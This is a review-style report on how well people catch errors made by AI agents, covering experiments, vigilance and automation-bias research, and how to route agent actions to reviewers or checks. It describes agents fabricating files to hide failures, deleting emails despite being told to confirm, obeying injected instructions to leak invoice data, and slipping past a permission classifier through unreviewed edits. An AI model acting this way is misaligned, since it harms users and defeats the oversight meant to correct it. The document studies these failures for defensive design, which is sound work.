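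People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a somewhat better guide to whether they had caught a mistake than their ratings of how confident they were. In *Looks Fine to Me*, sixteen participants fixed one of their two silent defects and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost one point more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task they got right. The ratings were useful only for comparing a person's own tasks, because people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than people who gave themselves low ones.

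Participants also spent longer on the tasks in which they recognised the defect, 10.8 minutes on average against 5.8. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that spending longer helps people catch one. Successful participants spent a larger share of their time not typing, possibly because they were reading and thinking. Heart rate and eye movements did not reliably predict who would succeed.

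The share of silent defects that people fixed rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers. These percentages are rough because the beginner group had only six members and the advanced group seven. People who often handed multi-step work to an agent were no better at finding its mistakes than people who rarely did, so these results give employers little reason to treat frequent use of agents as a qualification for reviewing them.

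The catch rate rose from 27.8% in the first three tasks to 51.4% in the last three. Between the two rounds, participants saw how their solutions had performed. Afterwards, they aimed their checks better and read the results better, but they did not check more often, since about nine in ten had already gone beyond the required tests. In the first round, 11 of the 15 participants who produced evidence of the defect recognised it; in the second, 19 of 20 did. When Dissanayake and colleagues allowed for differences between tasks, only the gains in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant.

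Every participant received the results, so this improvement could have come from feedback, practice or both. It is also unclear how much of it would last. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Two of every three tasks in the study contained planted errors, and such suspicion may fade at work when reviewers go for weeks without finding any.

Some evidence suggests that it fades much faster than that. When a silent defect came directly after a task that had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. An obvious failure may therefore make people careful for only the next task. However, the 11 cases came from only six people, and one more catch would have doubled the rate. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems right. Across all tasks, participants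 did about equally well before and after a visible failure, at 39% and 40%.

### What developers do at work

Participants in an experiment have no colleagues who depend on their code. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more if the work were serious. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed experienced developers about how they check agents in their jobs, but did not measure how many errors the developers catch.

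The developers looked more closely when other people's work depended on the result. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions based on what that developer knew about it. Another sometimes reviewed an agent's changes to existing software more strictly than a person's. A third was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype that only had to work in a demonstration.

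Most of the time, though, the developers used shortcuts. Besides taking the agent's plan as proof of what it had done, they often took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to look at the code. That might work with excellent tests, and several developers said that everything depended on the tests' quality. Ordinary tests can miss defects, as they did with all the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*.

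Developers also skimmed lists of changed functions, the agent's summaries or diagrams they had asked it to draw. A diagram can show that a component is missing but is unlikely to reveal a wrong comparison on a single line. When the work was unfamiliar, developers tended to trust the agent. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but this method fails whenever both make the same mistake.

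Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more work than anyone could check in full, rather than as laziness. That is fair, but being necessary does not make the shortcuts reliable. We cannot judge their reliability from the interviews, because developers can only describe errors that somebody eventually noticed.

Reports of failures help to explain how review goes wrong, but they don't show what share of errors users catch, because people rarely file a report about an error they stopped. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and their users' files, and finds that the user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the files.

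### Email, purchases and documents

There are few direct measurements outside programming, but two recent experiments counted how many wrong actions and how many correct actions people stopped, so they give both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recruited 80 volunteers to review an agent's requests involving email, documents and purchasing. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to send only summary totals to an external auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks normal, so the reviewer can recognise the problem only by connecting the file to the source of its contents.

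Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Twenty volunteers saw a conventional approval prompt with a short description of the action. They refused 54 of 120 unsafe requests (a hit rate of 45%) and 10 of 120 legitimate ones (a false-alarm rate of 8%). Other groups saw more background. The group with the most elaborate screen had a hit rate of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 14%, so what reviewers can see may matter as much as how careful they are.

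Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide whether to approve each action stopped about 60% of the actions that went too far and about 6% of the actions that the task required.

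Mistakes are less clearly defined in this experiment than in the others. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested. Many of them may have understood that the call went beyond the task but found it useful. Only 7 approved a public post about the user's travels. Excluding the airport call, one of the seven actions, would raise the hit rate by eight percentage points, to about 68%.

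Other studies of everyday tasks describe how people supervise agents but don't give comparable rates. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched web agents use sites designed to manipulate visitors. Supervision helped, largely because participants stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected. But their attention narrowed, and eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and the live screen and often missed actions as the page changed. Stopping the agent at every surprise could also interrupt a lot of correct work.

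*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) had people edit an agent's plans and follow its steps in tasks such as planning a trip or exchanging currency. It mainly assessed the quality of the plans and the accuracy of the resulting actions, which depend on both the person and the agent. The agent used GPT-3.5, an already old model. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed small but consequential errors when they read through an agent's steps.

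### Why the catch rates cannot be pooled

As the table shows, the conditions differed too much to combine these results into a single estimate of how well people review agents.

| Study | Participants | How common the errors were | Errors caught | Correct items stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One planted command per session | 14% | Not reported |
| scalex.dev | Players of an online game | About 34% of commands | 66% | No overall figure |
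| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | A silent defect in a third of tasks, a visible failure in another third | 39% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 50% of requests | 45% | 8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 39% of actions | 60% | 6% |

The game is so large that it would outweigh the other four studies, so both figures here exclude it. Pooling the errors from those four studies gives a catch rate of 25%, mostly because Anthropic had so many testers. Averaging the four studies' percentages gives 39%. Neither figure describes a real group of reviewers, and choosing between them would be arbitrary.

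One reason is that the studies define catching an error differently. Anthropic's testers had to refuse a command, while the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* had to find and repair a defect. The studies also chose their errors in different ways. Catch rates for different errors ranged from 8% to 75% within one experiment, so replacing two or three tasks could change the average more than replacing all the participants.

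Participants also had different reasons to be suspicious. The game told its players to expect attacks, whereas Anthropic's testers had no such warning and saw dozens of routine prompts. Suspicious reviewers catch more wrong actions but also reject more correct ones, so catch rates alone cannot show which group judged better. Yan's participants caught a larger share of wrong actions and rejected a smaller share of correct ones than the volunteers who saw Hossain and colleagues' conventional prompt, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. This could be due to the people, but the prompts also differed. Yan's described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, whereas most of the unsafe requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment depended on earlier steps that the conventional prompt did not show.

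Errors were also far more common in most of these studies than they are likely to be at work. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, 54 of the 64 refusals under the conventional prompt were justified. At the retailer, where 20 of 1,000 refunds a day are wrong, a reviewer with the same hit and false-alarm rates would stop 9 wrong refunds and about 82 correct ones, so only one refusal in ten would be justified. This assumes the rates would stay the same, but Hossain and colleagues warn that professionals who rarely see a violation may behave differently from their volunteers.

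Comparisons within a study avoid most of these problems because people worked under broadly the same conditions. This applies to the differences between early and late prompts, generic and diagnostic checks, and familiar and alarming commands. The retailer can use these differences to decide what to watch for, but not to predict what share of errors its reviewer will catch. At the rates in the table, it would pay anywhere from about 7 to about 17 of its 20 wrong refunds a day. Its errors are rare, as they were in Anthropic's experiment, but unlike anyone in these studies, its reviewer knows the returns policy and sees the same kind of case all day.

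## Why attentive, qualified people miss errors

The refund reviewer gets practice from seeing the same kind of case all day, but people also start to miss things during such repetitive work. Psychologists have studied these lapses since the 1940s in radar operators, baggage screeners, radiologists and volunteers. They found that attention falls during a long watch, people miss rare targets more often than common ones, and a machine's wrong suggestion can lead even experts away from the right answer. Very little of this research involved AI agents, so it is more useful for explaining why a capable reviewer misses errors than for predicting how often.

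### Attention over a long watch

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on radar (*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). He devised a test as dull as the job. For two hours, people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in short, equal steps, and had to respond whenever it made a double-length step. Their attention began to lapse after about 30 minutes (*Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task*). Even highly motivated people struggled to last the two hours without mistakes (*Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*).

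Psychologists call the decline the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews some 75 years of research on the subject. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment with a similar clock, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. A manager who asks the refund reviewer to concentrate harder in the afternoon is therefore using a remedy that Mackworth found ineffective.

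Researchers still disagree about what declines. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found in the 1960s that people became more reluctant to report a doubtful signal (a shift in criterion, in signal detection theory) but could still tell signals from non-signals as well as before (their sensitivity). Other researchers, using a continuously moving clock hand, found that sensitivity fell. A third possibility is that people daydream or glance away for part of the session. They report nothing during those lapses, so hits and false alarms both fall, and Klein and Feltmate note that this is hard to distinguish from a combined change in criterion and sensitivity.

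The retailer would face the same ambiguity if its reviewer rejected fewer refunds after lunch. The reviewer might have become more lenient or less able to spot errors, or might be approving some refunds unread. Anthropic's testers also refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, although this may be partly because the testers who got that far differed from those who stopped earlier.

The clock test is harder than refund review in one respect, because the double step lasted only an instant, whereas a refund stays on the screen until the reviewer answers. A reviewer whose mind has wandered can read the refund again, though a tired one may not.

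### Rare errors

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 by varying how often a target appeared in a visual search task. People missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible too.

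This may be partly because people adjust their criterion to what they expect to find. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) analyse the effect in these terms in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Such an adjustment is tempting because it can reduce the total number of mistakes. If the refund reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible and counts a missed error and a needless rejection as equally bad, they should reject a refund only when the evidence is more than (1 − *e*)/*e* times as likely for a wrong refund as for a correct one, where *e* is the agent's error rate. When half the refunds are wrong, any evidence that favours "wrong" is enough, but when 2% are wrong, the evidence has to be more than 49 times as likely for a wrong refund.

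The table applies this rule to the reviewer described earlier, whose sensitivity is about 2.2, under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory:

| Agent's error rate | How many times likelier the evidence must be | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 86% | 14% |
| 10% | 9 | 53% | 2% |
| 2% | 49 | 24% | 0.2% |
| 0.2% | 499 | 4% | under 0.01% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. The hit rate falls from 86% to 4% only because the reviewer becomes less willing to reject. The people in the 2005 experiment shifted much less, and still found 70% of the targets when the target rate was 1%. The retailer would not want its reviewer to follow the rule if a wrong refund costs more than a delayed one. If it costs ten times as much, the required ratio at a 2% error rate drops from 49 to 4.9.

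Wandering attention is a rival explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. The two explanations call for different remedies. A reviewer who has become too lenient can be stricter, though this will produce more false alarms. Being stricter won't help with a refund that the reviewer hasn't taken in.

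Neither problem has proved easy to fix. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only attempt that helped people detect more rare targets mixed in short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also raised false alarms.

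As the agent improves, the retailer's reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of its errors. The earlier calculation, in which the agent's error rate fell from 2% to 0.2%, assumed that the reviewer's hit rate would stay the same. Fewer errors may still get through in total. At the rates from the 2005 experiment, a reviewer would miss 35 targets in 1,000 cases that contained 500, but only 3 in 1,000 cases that contained 10. The more serious danger is a misleading test, because an employer who tests reviewers on a set in which half the cases are wrong will probably measure a hit rate well above the one they achieve at work.

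In all of these experiments, people scanned for something, such as a weapon in an X-ray image or a hazard on the road. Checking an order number against a photograph involves more reasoning and less scanning, so the effect could be smaller or larger there.

### Wrong advice from a reliable machine

Unlike a radar operator, who starts with a blank screen, a refund reviewer starts with the agent's answer. The tendency to favor that answer is called automation bias. Aviation researchers studied it before doctors did, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

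In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying findings. Each mammogram had a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

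| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others but still rated most of those mammograms incorrectly. When the suggestions were correct, the three groups performed almost the same. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases the AI system got right would not have learned which of them could correct the system's errors.

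These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, not with no suggestions, so some of the gap may be help from the right suggestions rather than harm from the wrong ones. The 30% error rate in the main set was also far higher than a hospital would accept from a real product. That probably makes the result more worrying, because frequent errors gave the radiologists more chances to grow suspicious.

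A smaller experiment is more favourable to experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI findings, some of which marked harmless features as aneurysms. On the scans with false findings, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI findings, but in only 7 of 30 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and was 19 both times for very experienced readers.

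Experience helped readers in both experiments, but the results differ on whether it can protect a reader completely. With five very experienced radiologists in one experiment and nine readers altogether in the other, the difference could be due to chance. It could also be due to the task. An aneurysm reader can inspect the marked spot and see whether anything is there, while a BI-RADS category is a graded judgement, and a neighbouring category may look defensible. If the task explains the difference, a refund reviewer would be less likely to accept a wrong order number, which they can check against the photograph, than a wrong estimate of how badly the jacket was torn.

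Reliability also weakens the incentive to check. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less reason to make an effort as an AI system becomes more accurate, so they can perform worse with a more accurate system than with a less accurate one. Suppose a thorough check of a refund takes one minute and never fails. At an error rate of 2%, the reviewer finds an error every 50 minutes on average. At 0.2%, it takes more than eight hours, so a reviewer could check carefully for a full day and find nothing. Reviewers who ease off are responding sensibly to what they have seen, and it may be months before their employer discovers the errors they missed.

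### Whether a person and an AI system do better together

If people follow wrong advice and overlook rare errors, adding a person to a good AI system might not improve its results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the system's output, much as the refund reviewer does.

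The analysis expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Combinations of people and AI beat people working alone by 0.64, but fell short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. That shortfall was 0.27 in tasks where people chose among fixed options. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the combinations did better by 0.19, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The 0.27 shortfall is the relevant figure for reviewers, because approving and rejecting are choices among fixed options.

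Much depended on who was better to begin with. Where people alone outperformed the AI system, the combination beat both, by 0.46 on average. Where the system alone was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments illustrates both outcomes, with the same design and an AI system of the same accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
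| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on the machine. People who could barely identify a fake hotel review had little basis for deciding which of the system's answers to overrule, so their changes did more harm than good. This is a hypothesis, but before appointing a reviewer, employers can check how well that person does the task without the agent.

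*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor to the 2024 analysis from the same research group, finds much the same pattern. Across 1,955 results, combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI system alone, combinations fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. The 2024 analysis covered mostly traditional AI rather than systems that generate text or images, but the similar newer results indicate that the losses are not limited to older technology.

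Results vary widely around these averages, and employers may be able to control some of that variation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and finds that most of the experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their decisions had been right. Human–AI combinations tended to beat the better of the two working alone when people received both explanations from the AI system and feedback on outcomes, but tended to do worse when people received explanations without feedback. This may be because people can't learn which explanations to believe until they find out which answers were wrong. The experiments being compared also differed in other ways, and the paper calls for experiments that vary feedback directly.

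The meta-analyses do not by themselves show that review is not worth doing, because they pool measures such as accuracy and quality, and accuracy treats a missed error and a needless rejection as equally bad. By that measure, the refund reviewer does worse than the agent alone. But the reviewer stops 14 wrong refunds a day while delaying 49 correct ones, which benefits the retailer if a wrong refund costs more than three and a half times as much as a delay. When an action cannot be undone, such as emailing a customer's address to a stranger, an error could be thousands of times as harmful as a delay.

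### Rejecting good advice

The hotel-review result, in which people reduced accuracy from the system's 73% to 69%, shows algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's good advice. This is the opposite of automation bias. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of both.

A large experiment on whether overseers correct a biased system found that people relied very little on AI advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mostly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend money to.

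The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes, and had received a loan and decided how much to return. In the hiring version, the professional earned more if the chosen applicant had solved more sums, and in the banking version, if the applicant had returned more money. The researchers used these results to train two kinds of AI system. The "generic" one used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans. The "fair" one did not use either. One group of professionals chose without AI, a second saw the fair system's recommendations and a third saw the generic system's. The researchers told the third group in advance that relying on the generic system could lead them to discriminate.

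The warning made no visible difference to how often people followed the advice. According to a summary by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, participants followed it 55% of the time whether or not the system was biased. Choosing at random from each pair of applicants would have matched the system's advice 50% of the time. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation, but the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it.

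The biased system influenced professionals' choices even though they barely followed it. Professionals who chose without AI slightly favoured women. With the fair system that preference disappeared, and with the generic system it turned into discrimination against women. The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, to about the same degree with or without AI. When they overrode the fair system, they did so partly in favour of the kind of applicant they already preferred.

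Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The 55% figure supports that conclusion with respect to how much people relied on the advice. For oversight, it matters more that participants departed from the advice about as often when it came from a fair system as when it came from a biased one, so their departures did little to correct the bias.

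The experiment is a demanding test of oversight in some ways. The professionals earned money for picking the best performers but not for being fair. The two systems would also have recommended the same applicant in many pairs, which leaves less room for a difference to appear. But real employers also tend to reward performance. In 13 follow-up interviews, participants saw themselves as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge company guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that nobody told them how their decisions had turned out.

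The radiologists followed a machine into error, while the recruiters made little use of one that would have earned them money. Experience with the system may explain part of the difference, because the radiologists, unlike the recruiters, had just watched it get ten cases right in a row. The recruiters also believed that they could judge a person's softer qualities better than a machine could, and they particularly doubted that it could rate an interview. A campaign against automation bias alone could easily make matters worse, because reviewers who trust the agent less will also reject more of its correct refunds.

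### Whether agents make their reviewers worse

The causes described so far lie in the task and in ordinary human psychology. Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that working with agents damages the abilities a reviewer needs.

The idea goes back to "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of the situation, leaving them least prepared to step in when it matters most. At the retailer, the agent would handle the thousands of simple refunds from which employees once learned how returns go wrong. Without that practice, the reviewer would then face the unusual cases, such as a jacket bought with two gift cards and returned in a different country.

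Mitchell and colleagues add two steps that are specific to modern AI and can occur without any developer intending them. First, developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's reactions, including whether users approve of what the system does. If tired reviewers approve fluent summaries without checking them, and developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make it easier still to approve without checking. Second, an agent that can predict what its reviewer is unlikely to inspect could keep its failures there.

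The argument is plausible, but its parts rest on very different sources of evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. For their claims about reviewers, they rely heavily on Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews with 17 developers and on first-hand accounts, such as one user's complaint that approving an agent's steps had become "stultifying". Such accounts are good evidence that the work is tedious, but they cannot establish that anyone became a worse reviewer, because nobody measured whether these people's performance changed.

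Most of the evidence for actual decline is older or concerns other kinds of automation. The claim that operators who merely monitor a system lose track of it rests on 1995 work by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, and the claim about boredom rests on a 2013 study of people supervising several unmanned vehicles. For loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence from doctors who used AI in colonoscopies and people who wrote essays with a chatbot, all of whom were using AI to do their own work. The comparison is reasonable for the users Mitchell and colleagues are mainly concerned with, who also oversee their agents, such as a programmer with a coding agent. It is weaker for the refund employee, whose whole job is to review.

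The loop between tired reviewers and agent training is the least supported part of the argument, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". They can point to research in which people preferred chatbots that flattered them. That research shows that approval doesn't always reflect quality, but not that an agent has learned to exploit its reviewers' fatigue. A company could prevent the loop by keeping routine approvals out of the training data or, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, by auditing approvals against an independent measure of how well people review.

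They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often while a long plan is still running. That makes agents harder to review, but it doesn't rule out learning. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* improved within a single session in which they saw their results. However, improvement over a few hours with feedback is weak evidence that reviewers would improve over a year without it, which is closer to most reviewers' situation.

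The weaker claim, that people review worse as agents get better, has stronger support, because the research on rare targets backs it without assuming that reviewers lose their abilities. If reviewers miss errors only because errors are rare, an employer could quickly improve their performance by changing the mix of cases, but that will not restore judgement that the job has worn away. To tell the two causes apart, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers of the same agent for many months, hold the error rate steady and measure what they catch.

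## Deciding which actions go to a person

An organisation can choose which of the agent's actions reach a reviewer, though it has little control over how the reviewer's attention drifts. The best candidates for review are actions that could do serious harm, that would be hard to undo, and that a person can judge. Fixed limits, automated checks and sampling afterwards can deal with the rest, which leaves the reviewer more time for each case.

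### Sorting the actions

The organisation first lists everything the agent can do that has an effect outside its own working notes. The refund agent's list includes paying money, writing to customers and editing their records, but not looking up orders, which changes nothing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends naming the person who is responsible for the decision behind each such effect, because otherwise nobody can settle the cases that go to review. Whoever sorts the list then asks how much harm a wrong action would do, whether the organisation could undo it, and whether a reviewer could tell it from a correct one.

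The harm an action could do includes harm to people outside the company, and harm in rare bad cases as well as in the usual ones. For example, a refund of a few euros is usually harmless, but the confirmation email could contain another customer's address.

It is easy to overestimate how reversible an agent's actions are, because returning the agent to an earlier state does not undo what it did to anything else. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35. In most of the others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. These counts are rough because an AI model classified the runs. Undoing a mistake also depends on someone noticing it in time, and customers who are overpaid seldom report it.

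To show that a reviewer could judge an action, the sorter should be able to name a check that would tell a right decision from a wrong one in the time available. For the torn jacket, the reviewer can compare the photograph with the order. If a customer claims that a jacket is counterfeit, a photograph may not settle the matter, and an approval prompt would then add only a delay and a signature.

Published guidance tends to leave out whether a person could judge the action. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it can change data, how reversible its effects are, which permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. It lists large refunds among the actions that people should oversee. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the agent should turn to a person if its chance of success falls below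 a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. Under this rule, an irreversible action would go to a person even if no person could judge it. The threshold can also miss mistakes, because an agent may be just as confident after opening the wrong order as after opening the right one.

Sorters may also disagree about which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict-compliance reviewer, and each labelled 125 actions by a coding agent as safe, needing approval or forbidden. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Because the assigned roles built in some of the disagreement, the figure is weak evidence of how far people would differ. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious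 one only 45, which is mainly a difference in tolerance for risk. A company can reduce such differences by writing down how large a loss it accepts without review.

### Four ways to handle an action

After answering the three questions, the organisation can assign each kind of action by going down this list and stopping at the first item that fits:

1. Block the action with a fixed limit if the agent never needs it, or if a mistake would be serious and no reviewer could recognise it.
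2. Use an automated check if a program can establish whether the action is correct.
3. Hold the action for a person if a mistake would be serious or hard to undo and a reviewer could recognise it.
4. Let the remaining actions go ahead, and have a person review a sample later.

For the refund agent, the result might look like this:

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can the retailer undo it? | Could a reviewer tell? | Treatment |
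|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send customer data to an outside address | Serious | No | Not needed, as the agent never has to do this | Fixed limit |
| Pay for an expensive jacket that the customer calls counterfeit | Serious | Partly | Not from a photograph | Fixed limit: no payment until the warehouse has inspected the jacket |
| Refund more than the customer paid | Moderate | Partly | Yes, but so can a program | Automated check |
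| Pay a large refund to a customer with two similar orders | Serious | Partly | Yes, by comparing photograph and order | Person before payment |
| Pay a small refund where only one order matches | Small | Partly | Yes | Later sample |

A **fixed limit** works as well on the thousandth action as on the first and needs nobody's attention. It has to operate outside the agent, because the agent may not follow instructions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends enforcing these limits at the gateway between the agent and its tools.

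A limit also blocks justified exceptions, which may be why people hesitate to set one. One group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of the 140 rules. This group stopped about 40% of the actions that exceeded the user's request, compared with about 60% in the group that decided on every action separately. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when the prompt appeared. The two designs differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show why the group with rules approved more excessive actions. But an "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so it gives none of the protection of a limit.

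An **automated check** can examine every action without tiring. Simple checks, such as comparing a refund with the price paid, are very reliable, but checks that have to interpret what a user wanted are much less reliable.

**Approval by a person** is the only treatment that brings human judgement to an unforeseen case in time to prevent harm. It takes time and attention, so the number of cases matters. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls were irreversible, which suggests that people could review most of the irreversible ones. However, Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and the share must be higher among actions with real effects, because many tool calls only look something up. AWS also recommends a time limit after which an unanswered request passes to a second reviewer or falls back to a safe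 default. For a refund, the safe default is to withhold the money and tell the customer. If the software instead approved requests when time ran out, reviewers would check the smallest share of them on the busiest days.

**A later sample** takes little work to review, but the review comes too late to protect the customers in it. OpenAI recommends human oversight of high-risk actions until confidence in the agent grows, which implies that some actions can eventually move from approval to sampling. The retailer should decide in advance what evidence would justify the move. A long run of approvals is not enough, because a reviewer who misses errors would produce the same record.

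The law may override this way of sorting actions, because under the ICO's draft guidance an agent's decisions about individuals do not count as human decisions just because a person later reviews a sample of them.

### What automated checks miss

The best-documented automated check is in Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it sorts a coding agent's actions. Reading and searching need no approval, and neither do edits to files inside the project, because users can inspect and reverse them with version control. Most other actions go to a classifier, which first applies a quick filter that leans towards blocking, then reasons at greater length about anything the filter flags.

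Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real cases where the agent had gone further than the user wanted. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the excessive actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic says the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

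The results were far worse on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the system on 128 requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits, and examined 253 actions that changed something. The system let through 81% of the actions that went too far. The classifier never judged edits inside the project, which made up more than a third of the 253 actions. Among the 160 actions it did judge, it missed 70% of the excessive ones and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

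Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to the difference in workload. Anthropic has since strengthened the check, and by August 2026 the check's miss rate on a set of artificial test cases had fallen from 12% to 7%.

Agents often used the unjudged edits to do things that the classifier would have examined as commands. Other review rules can leave the same gap, so an organisation should sort actions by their effect rather than by the tool that produces them. If the retailer sends only payments above 200 euros to a reviewer, the agent can still give away 300 euros without review, as store credit or as two payments of 150.

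A check can also select cases for people instead of blocking them. Suppose the retailer had a check for refunds with the same miss and false-alarm rates as these tests of Claude Code. Of 1,000 refunds with 20 errors, it would select the following:

| Rates borrowed from | Refunds sent to a person | Wrong refunds among them |
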